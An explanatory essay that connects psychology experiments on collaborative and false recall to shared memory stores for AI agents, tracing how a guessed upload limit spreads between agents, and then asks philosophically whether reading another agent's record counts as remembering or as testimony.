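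Errors spread easily when nobody could challenge them. On the final test, turn-takers recalled 22% of the false statements they had accepted themselves and 23% of those their partner had accepted, so a partner's mistake was about as likely to enter their account as their own. Pairs who had discussions also kept a few of the errors they had agreed on, and sometimes both members later repeated the same one. An AI agent that adds a note to a shared memory store is more like the turn-takers, unless the system requires another agent to question the note before others read it.

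Some, but not all, other experiments also favour discussion. In *Consensus collaboration enhances group and individual recall accuracy*, 135 people learned a word list and recalled it alone. A third of them then recalled it again in groups of three that had to agree on each word, a third in groups of three that took turns, and a third alone. Both kinds of group showed collaborative inhibition, but only the groups that had to agree became more accurate, and their members remained more accurate when they later recalled the list alone.

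Saraiva and Garrido review several experiments with films of crimes and accidents. Rossi-Arnaud and colleagues (2020) found that people who had discussed a questionnaire with a partner accepted fewer false statements, both an hour and a week later. Rivardo and colleagues (2013) found the reverse after a week. Their participants had read an inaccurate account of a car accident before the discussion, so both partners may already have believed the same false details. That can't be the whole explanation, because Karns and colleagues (2009) used a similar procedure and found that discussion reduced the effect of the inaccurate account.

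### When everyone makes the same mistake

Discussion can correct an error only if somebody in the group doesn't share it. Kensinger and colleagues use this point to explain why groups correct some kinds of false memory and amplify others. On test items that are unrelated or only loosely related to the studied material, people make different mistakes, and a member who hears two others reject an item will often drop it. But the word lists that lead people to falsely remember *window* push everyone towards the same false word, and Basden, Reysen and Basden (2002) found that collaboration can increase errors of this kind.

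Error rates from the earlier experiments show how large the difference could be. Suppose one member of a group of three falsely remembers *window*, and the other two form their memories independently. The error rate for that word was 84%, so the chance that at least one of the other two does not share the mistake is only 29% (1 − 0.84²). For an absent household object, the error rate was 9% before anyone had suggested it, so the chance is 99% (1 − 0.09²).

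Even so, a partner who has no memory of a toaster may not feel entitled to object, because that isn't the same as remembering that there was none.

Taking turns makes these shared errors worse. Thorley and Dewhurst (2006), in *Collaborative false recall in the DRM procedure*, gave such lists to individuals, pairs, trios and quartets. False recall rose in proportion to group size, and the groups under the most pressure to produce words made the most errors. Some increase is inevitable, because a larger group has more people who might think of the missing word. But Saraiva and Garrido report that groups that took turns produced more false words than nominal groups, in which the researchers pooled the errors of the same number of individuals. The pressure to speak probably did matter here, since participants had to come up with words instead of judging statements.

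The members of Thorley and Dewhurst's groups later recalled the lists alone. People who had taken turns produced about as many false words as before, while those who had talked freely produced fewer. Maswood, Luhmann and Rajaram repeated the comparison in 2022 with groups of three. Taking turns again led to more false recall during the group stage. But Saraiva and Garrido note that on the later individual test, people from both kinds of group produced more false words than people who had always worked alone, and those who had taken turns did only slightly worse than those who had talked freely. Members of the same group had also come to share false memories. Free discussion therefore reduced errors while the group worked together, but it didn't reliably stop members from picking up one another's errors.

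### From small groups to networks

Most experiments on collaborative recall involve two or three people, partly because larger groups are hard to bring into a laboratory. In *Memory Transmission in Small Groups and Large Networks* (2015), Christian Luhmann and Suparna Rajaram instead used a computer to simulate people who followed simple rules for storing and retrieving words. They based the rules on earlier findings from small groups. The simulation reproduced collaborative inhibition and the tendency of people who recall together to remember the same things.

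In simulations of large social networks, people influenced the memories of their partners and of their partners' partners, whom they never met. The simulations also predicted that collaborative inhibition would grow with group size until the nominal groups recalled nearly every word.

Gates and colleagues tested the prediction about group size on about 2,200 people recruited online. Participants studied 60 words and recalled them in chatrooms, alone or in groups of 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16. In the second of two experiments, participants took turns, as the simulated people had done, and a computer voice read out the other members' words. Nominal groups of four recalled 7.5 more words than working groups of four, but the gap was 0.4 words for groups of eight and 3.7 for groups of sixteen.

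Neither experiment showed the predicted increase. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations with the same numbers of groups, and the increase showed up clearly every time, so the experiments should have detected it if people behaved like the simulation. Adjusting the simulation's settings didn't make it match the results. The experiments differed from the simulation in that participants in groups of 16 reported time pressure and competition in the first experiment and waited a long time for their turns in the second. Since the simulation was wrong about groups of 8 and 16, its results for much larger networks are best treated as hypotheses. The results can't show whether large groups of people make more mistakes, because the researchers discarded every word that was not on the list.

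Another approach is to have people talk in pairs and control who talks to whom. Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016), in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, created fourteen communities of ten people. According to Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016), participants read about four fictitious Peace Corps volunteers and typed out what they remembered. Each participant then had two-and-a-half-minute online chats with three other members of their community, and finally recalled the stories alone again.

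The researchers wanted to know how far conversation had made the memories of the whole community more alike, which they called mnemonic convergence. Momennejad (2022), in *Collective minds*, explains the calculation. Each person's recall becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every item recalled correctly. The researchers compute how similar the rows are for each pair of people, and then take the average:

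convergence = average of s(i, j) over all pairs of members i and j

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between the memories of persons i and j. The effect of talking is the score after the conversations minus the score before them. A community of ten has 45 pairs, but when each person has three conversations, only 15 pairs talk. The memories of the other 30 pairs can become more alike only through other people, or because everyone is recalling the same stories a second time.

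Some communities consisted of two clusters of five people with few links between them, so information had to pass through more people to get from one side to the other. In the others, conversations were spread across the whole community. Memories became more alike in both kinds of community, but more so where conversations were spread out. The effect was strongest for pairs who had talked directly and weaker for pairs separated by more people.

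The order of conversations may matter too. *Collective minds* describes a second experiment that varied when people from different clusters talked. In *Bridge ties bind collective memories*, convergence rose by 0.22 when conversations between clusters came first and by 0.18 when conversations within clusters came first. The difference was borderline significant, with only twelve communities, but it is plausible because whatever passes between clusters early can still spread within them.

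These scores measure how similar people's memories are, not how accurate they are. Two people's memories become more similar when both forget the same detail. Brown and colleagues describe how conversation causes such shared forgetting. When a speaker recalls some details of an event, related details that go unmentioned become harder for both the speaker and the listener to remember. The effect appeared even among strangers in New York who discussed their own different memories of 11 September 2001.

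Coman suggests using this effect against misconceptions. If people keep repeating accurate information closely related to a misconception, they should become more likely to forget the misconception. But this forgetting depends on what people mention, whether or not it is true, so a popular false detail could also make people forget the true one that contradicts it.

In *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*, Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025) measured errors directly. They put 170 people in 17 networks much like Coman's and had them study ten lists of related words, each list missing its obvious theme word. Each person recalled the words alone, had three five-minute chats with different partners, and then recalled the words alone again.

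Both true and false recall increased after the chats. False recall seemed to rise more in networks with spread-out conversations, and true recall more in clustered ones. In the spread-out networks, people produced more false theme words in their second and third chats than in their first, but this increase was not reliable in the clustered networks. Valle and colleagues think that people in a cluster keep hearing the same studied words, while people in a spread-out network hear a greater variety, and so hear more words that bring the missing theme word to mind.

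The evidence for this difference between networks is fairly weak. Several of the main comparisons fell just above or just below the usual threshold for significance. The main tests of recall also treated the 170 participants as independent, although members of each network had influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. Participants took turns typing single words, a procedure the researchers chose because it produces more false recall. The experiment therefore shows how errors may spread when people have little chance to object.

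It is also unclear which kind of network makes people's memories most alike. In Valle and colleagues' experiment, true memories converged more in the clustered networks, the opposite of Coman's result. Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman (2021) ran a similar experiment on beliefs, in which people rated the accuracy of statements before and after discussing them. Beliefs converged equally in both kinds of network. There is more consistent evidence that conversation makes people's memories or beliefs more alike and that closely connected people influence each other most.

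### Who is able to object

A group member can correct a mistake from memory only if they saw what happened. In Gabbert and colleagues' study, the two witnesses in each pair had seen different films. Together they knew more than either did alone, but neither could check the details that only the other had seen. In the bank robbery experiment, both partners had watched the whole film, so either could say that the thief had worn boots. Correction works best when several people have seen the same thing and formed separate memories of it.

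In both the bank robbery experiment and the one where groups had to agree on each word, participants recalled the material alone before any discussion. Saraiva and Garrido acknowledge that this first recall may have made people less susceptible to the false statements. Discussion could therefore help less when people start talking immediately, as real witnesses often do.

Allowing people to object doesn't guarantee that they will. Brown and colleagues report that whoever talks most has the greatest influence on what a group later remembers, and that these dominant narrators seem to shape its memory more than people the group regards as experts. They add that details nobody mentions early are less likely to enter the shared version. A quiet member who remembers the boots may therefore have little effect, even in a group with no rule against interrupting.

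Members' memories also become less independent with each conversation. By the third conversation, two earlier partners had influenced what each of Coman's participants remembered. If they had all picked up the same mistake, further discussion would probably not have exposed it, even if each had first read the stories alone and remembered them correctly.

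## How a claim moves through a shared memory store

Agents that share a memory store have often seen different things, unlike the partners in the bank robbery experiment. One agent writes a sentence, and another reads it days later without knowing what prompted it. Whether the second agent can judge the sentence depends on which details survive, and software and language models can alter the text at several points before that agent reads it.

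Such stores became ordinary products in 2026. In March, GitHub announced that its coding assistant's memory was on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Tencent released a shared memory for teams in August, and Salesforce gave its agents a collective memory in December (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*). Kerner (2026) points out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that once a team's agents share context, a wrong fact harms the whole team.

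### Kinds of store

In a common message pool, or blackboard, every agent adds to and reads from one collection. *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) proposed such a pool. According to the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), this pool holds prompt-answer pairs, and software retrieves the relevant ones to help an agent with a new prompt.

Other systems use shared files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that appears to the agent as a folder of text documents, which it reads and edits with ordinary file tools. A store can hold up to 2,000 documents, and many sessions can share it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests that a company might give all its agents one read-only store and add a read-write store for each user.

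A vector database finds records by meaning. A model turns each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software turns the agent's query into an embedding too and returns the records whose embeddings are closest. Mem0, a commercial memory system introduced in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), is built around such a database.

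Layered stores have private and shared parts. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing multi-agent frameworks mostly shared everything or nothing. Several newer systems fall in between. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps some records private to one user and lets other records pass between users. MemClaw, a commercial service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026), can show a record to one agent, a team of agents or a whole customer organisation, or restrict it by a special policy. Its maker has since renamed it Caura, according to *Caura Explained* (alokrm, 2026). In SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), each user has separate memories, and the whole team shares skills.

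These designs overlap, since a layered store can also search by embedding. In all of them, a claim has to get from an event into a record and from the record into another agent's context window.

### From a failed upload to a record

Suppose an agent that handles disputed payments uploads a 12 MB scan to the test version of a payments service on 14 May. The upload fails without explanation. Smaller files have gone through before, so the agent infers a size limit, picks a likely round number, and writes, "The payments service rejects files over 10 MB."

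The agent saw one file fail once. The connection may have dropped, or the test version may have a limit that the live one lacks. The sentence leaves out five things a later reader would want to know, and a store could keep each one in its own field.

| Detail | In this case | Field that would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Perhaps there is a size limit" | Confidence, or a mark such as "untested" |
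| Date | 14 May | Time of the observation, separate from the time of writing |
| Scope | The test version only | Where the claim applies, separate from who may read it |
| Writer | The disputes agent | Identity of the agent and session |
| Observed or inferred | One failure observed, the limit inferred | Type of claim, with a link to the upload log |

Existing systems cover parts of this list. Margalit and colleagues define the writing of a record as

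w = (a, c, s, t, p)

where a is the agent that writes, c is the content, s is who may see it, t is its place in time, and p is its provenance. Their design also includes a confidence state. Collaborative Memory attaches the time, the user, the contributing agents and the resources they used to every record, and nobody can change these fields afterwards. They would identify the disputes agent and the payments service, but not whether the agent had observed the limit or guessed it. In Copilot, as GitHub (2026) describes it, a record has a subject, a fact, citations to lines of code, and a reason for remembering the fact.

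The record often comes from a separate extraction step rather than from the agent itself. This step picks out what seems worth keeping from the agent's work. In the 2025 version of Mem0, a language model receives a summary of the conversation so far, ten recent messages and the latest exchange, and produces a list of short candidate facts. If the exchange contains "The 12 MB upload failed, perhaps because of a 10 MB limit", the model could produce "Payments service has a 10 MB limit". This fact is shorter and easier to search for, but it omits the failed upload and the word "perhaps".

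Whether anyone can recover them depends on what else the store keeps. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), a shared workspace contains settings, generated code and version history, but never conversations, reasoning traces or logs of tool use. This avoids clutter, but it also leaves out the log of the failed upload, the only record that could show a colleague how little evidence supports the claim. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping an archive of original observations and linking each stored fact to its source. The paper proves that a reader can always get back to the observation as long as the links are valid. The proof holds whether or not the extracted fact is accurate, so it guarantees that a reader can find the upload log, but not that the 10 MB limit is correct.

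The people who remembered the karate champion breaking the block had made the same kind of substitution, but they had no transcript to check. A store can keep both the sentence and the log, which takes some extra disk space.

### Letting the claim in

Admission is the decision to let a claim into the shared store, where other agents can retrieve it. It can be as simple as saving a file. Anthropic's stores let agents write by default, and whatever one session saves becomes available to the other sessions that share the store. GitHub accepts Copilot memories about a code project only from the work of people with permission to change that project.

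Both rules concern who may write to the store, so they would admit the 10 MB claim, because the disputes agent is a legitimate writer doing its job. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such permissions do not determine which candidate claims should become shared and lasting. Developers have tested stricter rules, with mixed results.

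The scope of a claim is easy to lose at this point, partly because "scope" can mean the conditions under which the claim is true or, as in MemClaw, which agents can see it. An administrator might reasonably let the whole company see a note about uploads, but that doesn't make a fact about the test version true of the live one. *TRACE* (2026) separately records each statement's task and role, the period during which it is valid, and a link to its source. In its example, a genuine booking confirmation can still be traced to its source after someone has cancelled the booking, even though the statement no longer applies.

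A store could keep the 10 MB claim in a private area, hidden from other agents, until one of them had repeated the upload. Human memory has no comparable safeguard. Listeners can doubt a remark, but it can influence what they later remember without their approving it first.

### Merging with similar records

Suppose an agent that files monthly reports has already saved this note in the store: "Uploads over 10 MB to the payments service sometimes fail on slow connections." The two notes look like duplicates, and many systems try to merge duplicates to save space.

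In *Agentsensus* (2026), a shared memory for simulated story worlds, software compares each new statement with the whole store and selects up to five records with similarity scores above 0.70. A language model then checks whether any of them is equivalent to the new statement. If one is, the system lists both agents as owners of a single record and keeps the shorter of the two texts.

If the model treats the two upload notes as equivalent, the store keeps "The payments service rejects files over 10 MB". This drops the words "sometimes" and "slow connections", and with them another possible explanation for the failure. The record now has two owners, although only one of them made the claim. In *Agentsensus*, agents recall only records they own, so when the reports agent searches for its own experience of uploads, it gets the disputes agent's guess. Something similar happened to the witnesses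 who picked up details from each other's films, but here the software has replaced the reports agent's memory outright.

The 2025 version of Mem0 instead has a language model compare each candidate fact with the ten most similar records. The model then chooses whether to add the fact, use it to update a record, delete a record it contradicts, or do nothing. An update replaces the old text only if the new text contains more information. This should protect some details, but a qualifier such as "sometimes" may be lost if the model doesn't count it as information.

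Replacing a record can also undermine other records that cite it. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), an update changes a record's text and embedding but keeps its identification number. A note that cites record 212 as evidence will therefore still cite record 212 after the text there has changed. Anthropic's stores reduce this problem by keeping every earlier version of a document and recording which session wrote it, so an engineer can find the sentence about slow connections even after an agent has overwritten it.

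Developers know that merging can remove qualifications. The merging prompt in *DyadMem* (2026) includes an instruction to preserve conditions and exceptions that still hold and never to invent evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. For example, asking whether the payments service has an upload limit would not reveal that the word "test" was lost.

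One remedy is to keep every record instead of merging them. According to Mem0, its new method from April 2026 only adds records and overwrites nothing. The reports agent's note would remain intact alongside the bare 10 MB claim. But the number of records keeps growing, and Mem0 relies on ranking at retrieval to sort them, so the qualification helps only if it ranks high enough for an agent to see it. The same release stores agent-generated facts "with equal weight" to other facts, which is useful when an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but less useful when it has guessed a file limit. Anthropic offers a compromise for its file stores. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a process called "dreaming", which reorganises memory between sessions and combines what different agents have learned. It writes the result to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged.

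People also forget the qualifications on a claim over time, but someone who now remembers the limit as a fact can't look up an earlier version of the memory that included "perhaps".

### Indexing and retrieval

On 2 June, an agent that signs up new merchants has to send 14 MB of identity documents to the live payments service. It searches the store for advice on uploading large files. Most vector databases score each record by the cosine of the angle between its embedding r and the query's embedding q:

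similarity = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The 10 MB claim will score highly because it is about large files and the payments service.

The embedding usually reflects only the record's text, so the writer, date and evidence don't affect the score if they are in other fields. *MAP-Graph* (2026) notes that a score based on content alone can't show which source a record derives from or whether someone has since marked that source as untrusted. A relevant record may also no longer hold, a problem *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) tries to solve for teams whose decisions change.

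Stored fields therefore help only if the retrieval software uses them. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation from a database company, cautions that a field saved with a record doesn't automatically filter every search. To retrieve records, MemClaw finds those with similar meanings, removes any the agent may not see, works out which versions are current, attaches their provenance, and then ranks them.

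Collaborative Memory uses provenance to decide who may read a record. An agent a working for user u at time t can retrieve record m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Under this rule, an agent can read a record only if its user has access to every agent that contributed to the record and the reading agent has access to every resource those agents used. The sign-up agent could read the record if its user could also use the disputes agent and the sign-up agent could use the payments service. The rule protects confidential information, but it doesn't distinguish a measured limit from a guessed one.

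Dates can mislead a reader even when the software supplies them. In the design GitHub described in January 2026, Copilot puts the most recent memories about a project in the agent's prompt without searching. Chhikara and colleagues instruct the answering model to prefer the newest memory when two conflict. If the software merged the upload notes on 1 June and gave the result that date, the claim would look newer than a careful measurement from 20 May, although its evidence is older. The time of observation therefore needs its own field.

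People reconstruct a memory when they recall it, whereas a search of a memory store can repeatedly return the same sentence word for word. The drawback is that an old guess doesn't become vague over time, so its wording doesn't show its age.

### Use and write-back

The retrieved sentence is now in the sign-up agent's context window, along with the task and the 14 MB of documents. The agent splits the documents into two files of 7 MB each. This is adoption, which occurs when an agent asserts a retrieved claim or acts on it as true. If the record had included "inferred from one failed upload to the test version", the agent could have tried uploading the documents as a single file first, losing a few seconds if the upload failed.

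A human witness in this position usually has some memory to compare with what another person reports. The sign-up agent has never sent a large file to this service, so it has no memory that could make the claim seem wrong. Unlike a witness to a past event, though, it can often check the claim directly.

GitHub prompts Copilot's agents to read the cited lines of code and check whether they support a memory's claim before applying it. GitHub tested this by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines, and reports that the agents consistently caught them. The 10 MB claim would be harder to catch. An agent could check it against a settings file that contains the limit, but if the only evidence is the upload log, the agent can confirm only that a 12 MB file failed on 14 May, which doesn't establish that the limit is 10 MB.

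Checking also offsets some of the efficiency that makes shared memory attractive. In one of Rezazadeh and colleagues' experiments, agents answered five users' questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced the agents' calls to the article databases and other tools by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90%, so relying on earlier answers did no visible harm there. But the agents made fewer calls because they consulted the original articles less often, and an agent that skips the source can't notice that an earlier answer was wrong.

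Both 7 MB files go through. The sign-up agent then writes, "Payments service has a 10 MB upload limit. Splitting larger files works." Write-back is when an agent reads a claim in the store and saves it again as a new record. The new record looks like better evidence than the old one because it has a different writer and a later date, and it follows a successful upload to the live service. But the upload didn't test the claim, because 7 MB files would have gone through with or without a 10 MB limit.

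A field that names the parent record would make this visible. Margalit and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for memories that nobody can trace to an origin. They tested parent links in MemClaw with 50 chains of four records, each running from an observation to a hypothesis, a mitigation and a verification. They could trace every chain back to its start and identify each writer correctly. Their test software supplied all the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves links, but not that working agents will add them.

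Even without a link, a log may help. Anthropic's system records an agent's reads and writes, so an engineer could see that the sign-up agent opened the disputes agent's note shortly before writing its own. That would not prove that the first note led to the second, but it is more than anyone can learn about a person, who can't list every time they heard a story before telling it.

A claim can also stay in circulation longer because agents use it. GitHub deletes Copilot memories after 28 days to keep old information from building up, but it encourages agents in their prompts to refresh a memory's date by storing it again if its citations check out and it proved useful. Mem0 ranks recently accessed memories slightly higher. Both rules make sense if agents mostly reuse what is true. But the 10 MB claim would benefit too, because every agent that splits its files will find the advice useful and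 won't send the 12 MB file that could show it to be wrong.

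## Whether a record written by another agent is a memory

The sign-up agent split its documents because a note in the store gave a 10 MB limit. Developers call such a store a memory, but the sign-up agent had only read about an upload that the disputes agent saw. If a person did this, we would say they had taken someone's word for it, which philosophers call accepting testimony.

People treat memory and testimony differently. Someone who remembers locking the front door usually just walks on, but someone who hears from a neighbour that the door is locked may want to know whether the neighbour tried the handle. If a shared record counts as an agent's own memory, the agent may rely on it unless something seems wrong, whereas if the record is testimony, the agent should first consider who wrote it and how they knew.

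### What remembering requires

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a 1966 paper by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, "Remembering", which set out the causal theory of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions. Applied to a car accident, they say that a person remembers it only if:

1. The person represents the accident, in words, images or some other way, within certain limits of accuracy.
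2. The person observed the accident.
3. The experience produced a lasting state in the person, and that state helps to produce the representation now.

The lasting state is a memory trace. Martin and Deutscher thought that the trace must have a feature corresponding to each detail a person can recall from the experience.

The third condition deals with lucky accidents. In *Remembering and relearning*, Álvarez describes a witness who has completely forgotten a crash. A stranger who knows nothing about the crash persuades him that he once saw one, and happens to get every detail right. The witness now has an accurate picture of something he observed, but he doesn't seem to remember it, because his experience played no part in producing that picture.

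Martin and Deutscher's best-known case is harder. Kent is in an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, so Gray repeats the details to him. Kent later forgets that conversation but retains what Gray said. A causal chain does run from Kent's experience of the accident, through Gray, to his present account. Martin and Deutscher still denied that Kent remembers the accident, because the trace the experience left in him is gone.

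Philosophers call this relearning. According to *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (2018), the causal theory includes memory traces partly to distinguish relearning from remembering. The philosopher Sarah Robins, whom Álvarez quotes, compares the difference to that "between eyewitness testimony and hearsay".

The sign-up agent got the 10 MB claim much as Kent got his story from Gray. But Kent had been in the accident, while the sign-up agent wasn't involved in the failed upload, so it fails the second condition as well as the third. Someone who remembers an event can often recall further details. Like Kent, who can repeat only what Gray told him, the sign-up agent can't add anything to the note. If you asked it whether the upload failed immediately or after a minute, it would have to guess or look for the log.

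An agent's own old notes are hardly better candidates for memory than another agent's records. Martin and Deutscher imagined a student who burns chemistry formulas into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during an exam. The information never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. An agent that opens its own note from last week is in a similar position.

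Storing information outside the head doesn't by itself rule out remembering it. Martin and Deutscher also imagined creatures who can remember nothing without the factory-made metal boxes they carry. They thought these creatures could remember as people do, because the creatures don't ask the box questions about the past but simply remember while connected to it. An agent that searches a store and reads the text it returns is more like the student with the burned palm.

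### The argument that the reader is being told

The causal theory supports a short argument about shared records:

1. Remembering an event requires a causal link, through a trace, to one's own experience of it.
2. The reader of another agent's record has no such link to the event.
3. So the reader does not remember the event, but is being told about it.

One problem with the first premise is that it covers only events. Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) notes that people can remember that Caesar invaded Britain without having been there. "The payments service rejects files over 10 MB" states a general fact. Schacter and Tulving suggested in 1982 that computers could have memories of general facts, but not of events in their own past, because remembering those requires an awareness of one's own identity.

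This objection narrows the premise, but the record still isn't a memory. People remember Caesar's invasion because they retained what they learned about it, but they were being told about it when they first read of it. The sign-up agent was likewise reading about the limit for the first time on 2 June, and a later session that starts with an empty context window will be in the same position.

#### Remembering without a trace

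The philosopher Kourken Michaelian rejects the first premise even for events. His simulation theory holds that remembering is a form of imagining. The mental system that pictures next week's dinner also pictures last week's, using any available information, which can include other people's accounts. The picture needs no trace of that particular event to count as a memory, as long as the system is working reliably and is being used to represent an event from the person's own past.

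This theory makes Kent hard to exclude, since he may have a reliable system and an accurate picture. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016), Michaelian excluded him by requiring that the rememberer contribute at least some of the content. Álvarez reports that Michaelian later abandoned this requirement because it rested on intuitions about such cases rather than on evidence about how memory works. Álvarez concludes that relearning can be a way of remembering if the simulation theory is right. He gives the example of an adult who recalls an event from age three. The adult may have forgotten the event, heard about it from their parents, and then forgotten hearing about it.

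If Michaelian and Álvarez are right, Kent may remember his accident. But the theory still requires the event to be part of the rememberer's own past, and the failed upload is part of the disputes agent's past. Dropping the causal condition therefore helps an agent that reads its own notes more than one that reads a colleague's. Even an agent that reads its own notes needs them to be accurate. Michaelian's paper describes someone who relearns the past from a diary with false entries and mistakes the resulting false picture for a memory.

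#### Remembering someone else's experience

Shoemaker asked whether it is true only by definition that people remember just their own experiences. He introduced the term quasi-memory for knowledge of a past event that corresponds to someone's experience of it, as a memory does, though the experience may be another person's. In a stricter version, the experience must also cause the knowledge in the way experiences cause memories, so every ordinary memory is still a quasi-memory.

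A shared record probably doesn't give its reader even a quasi-memory in the stricter sense, because Shoemaker agreed with Martin and Deutscher that a causal chain like the one through Gray is the wrong kind. A copy of the disputes agent's entire context window would be a better candidate than a one-line note. Even if the note did qualify, its reader could still be surprisingly ignorant, as Shoemaker showed for quasi-memories in general.

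Suppose you remember an explosion in New York. Even if a distant galaxy contains an exact duplicate of the city, you can ignore it because you have never been to that galaxy. If you only quasi-remember the explosion, the observer could have been anyone, anywhere, so you can't tell which city it was unless you can trace the causal chain back to the observer. Roache (2006) similarly argues in *A defence of quasi-memory* that from a quasi-memory of doing something, you can infer only that somebody did it.

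A duplicate New York is far-fetched, but duplicate software services are common. An agent that has worked only with the live payments service knows that its own observations are of the live version, but an agent reading a shared note doesn't know which version the writer was using.

Shoemaker also imagined a quasi-memory of a stone rolling down a hill. If the top half of the descent comes from one observer and the bottom half from another, there may have been two stones and two hills. Merging records can cause the same problem. For example, a 12 MB upload to the test version fails, two 7 MB uploads to the live version succeed, and no agent sees all three. The merged record, "A 12 MB file failed, but two 7 MB files went through," sounds like a comparison made by one agent.

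Philosophers also disagree about whether a memory keeps its meaning when it moves into another mind. Marya Schechtman argues that some of a memory's content depends on the rest of the person's psychology and will be lost in the move. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that the content depends on the person's relations to their physical and social surroundings. On the second view, "the payments service" in the disputes agent's note might mean the test version even if every reader takes it to mean the live one. Even if the note is called a quasi-memory, readers still need to find out who wrote it and where that agent was working.

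#### Copies of one model

The second premise assumes that the reader and the writer are different subjects, but the two agents may run on the same model weights. If copies of a model are one subject, the sign-up agent was reading about its own upload.

Shoemaker's discussion of people who split in two like amoebas suggests a limit to this reply. He was willing to say that both resulting people remember what the original person did before the split. By analogy, two copies of a model share whatever past they had before their sessions began, but the failed upload came later, in a session that only one of them had.

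Another of Shoemaker's examples is closer to a shared store. In it, blood carries memories, so a transfusion gives the patient a few memories of the donor's actions. Shoemaker didn't think this would turn the patient into the donor, but he thought a person's own memories must outnumber those from any one donor. An agent with a long working session and one borrowed note is like the patient. An agent that begins with nothing and loads all its information from a common store has no majority of memories of its own, which makes it more plausible that many sessions belong to one subject.

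Even so, the note would then be the subject's own, and the case of the burned palm suggests that reading one's own note isn't remembering. Identical weights also don't support the claim, because the disputes agent's guess is no better founded if the sign-up agent would have made it too.

The conclusion applies only to sentences in which an agent has stated what it believes. Some information in a store is neither memory nor testimony. If the sign-up agent opens the upload log, it is examining evidence that software produced automatically, much as a detective examines a footprint. It has to decide what the failure means, but it isn't relying on another agent's interpretation.

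### Whether the whole group remembers

A different reply is that the agents and their store remember together, even if no single agent does. The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory describes how couples and groups do this. For example, one partner might remember the finances and the other the way to the airport, and each knows what to ask the other. Together they have access to much more than either could remember alone.

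In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. The members of each pair studied 64 facts from categories such as food, history and television without talking, then separately wrote down what they remembered. The researchers told some pairs which person was responsible for each category.

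| Pairs | Items recalled, no assigned categories | Items recalled, assigned categories |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Without instructions, the couples remembered more than the strangers, though Wegner and colleagues admit this difference was not very robust. When partners were assigned categories to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers. The researchers think the instructions interfered with the couples' existing, unspoken division of labour.

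The same paper notes that some computers share memory by reading from and writing to a single storage area, a "luxury" that people lack because their brains aren't connected. People instead need a mental directory of who knows what. Agents with a common store can do without the directory, but it also lets people know who their information comes from. A woman who asks her partner about the bills knows that he pays them, whereas the sign-up agent could find the upload limit without knowing that the disputes agent existed.

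Transactive memory is compatible with the view that records are testimony. It describes what a couple can remember together, but a partner who asks the other where the candles are is still relying on testimony. A team of agents could likewise have a functioning group memory in which each agent relies on what the others report.

Sutton and Windhorst quote an older couple talking about two shows they saw on their honeymoon. Neither spouse can name them at first. The wife recalls that John Hanson was in one, her husband says "Desert Song", and she recognises the title at once. Sutton and Windhorst think such a couple may be remembering together, because both contribute fragments of experience. The wife can confirm the title because she was there, whereas the sign-up agent has no experience of its own from which to recognise the 10 MB limit.

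### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can include objects outside the body, a view known as the extended mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it, because the information plays the same role for both of them.

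They listed four features that make Otto's case convincing. The 10 MB record lacks the last one.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The 10 MB record |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | He rarely acts without consulting it | Depends on whether the agent searches the store before acting |
| Easy access | He can look things up without difficulty | Depends on whether the search returns the record |
| Automatic endorsement | He believes whatever he finds in it | The sign-up agent acted on it without checking |
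| Past endorsement | He consciously accepted each entry, and wrote it down for that reason | Only the disputes agent had accepted it |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed something in the past to believe it now. They suggested that people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever consciously accepting them. They asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but declined to give a general answer.

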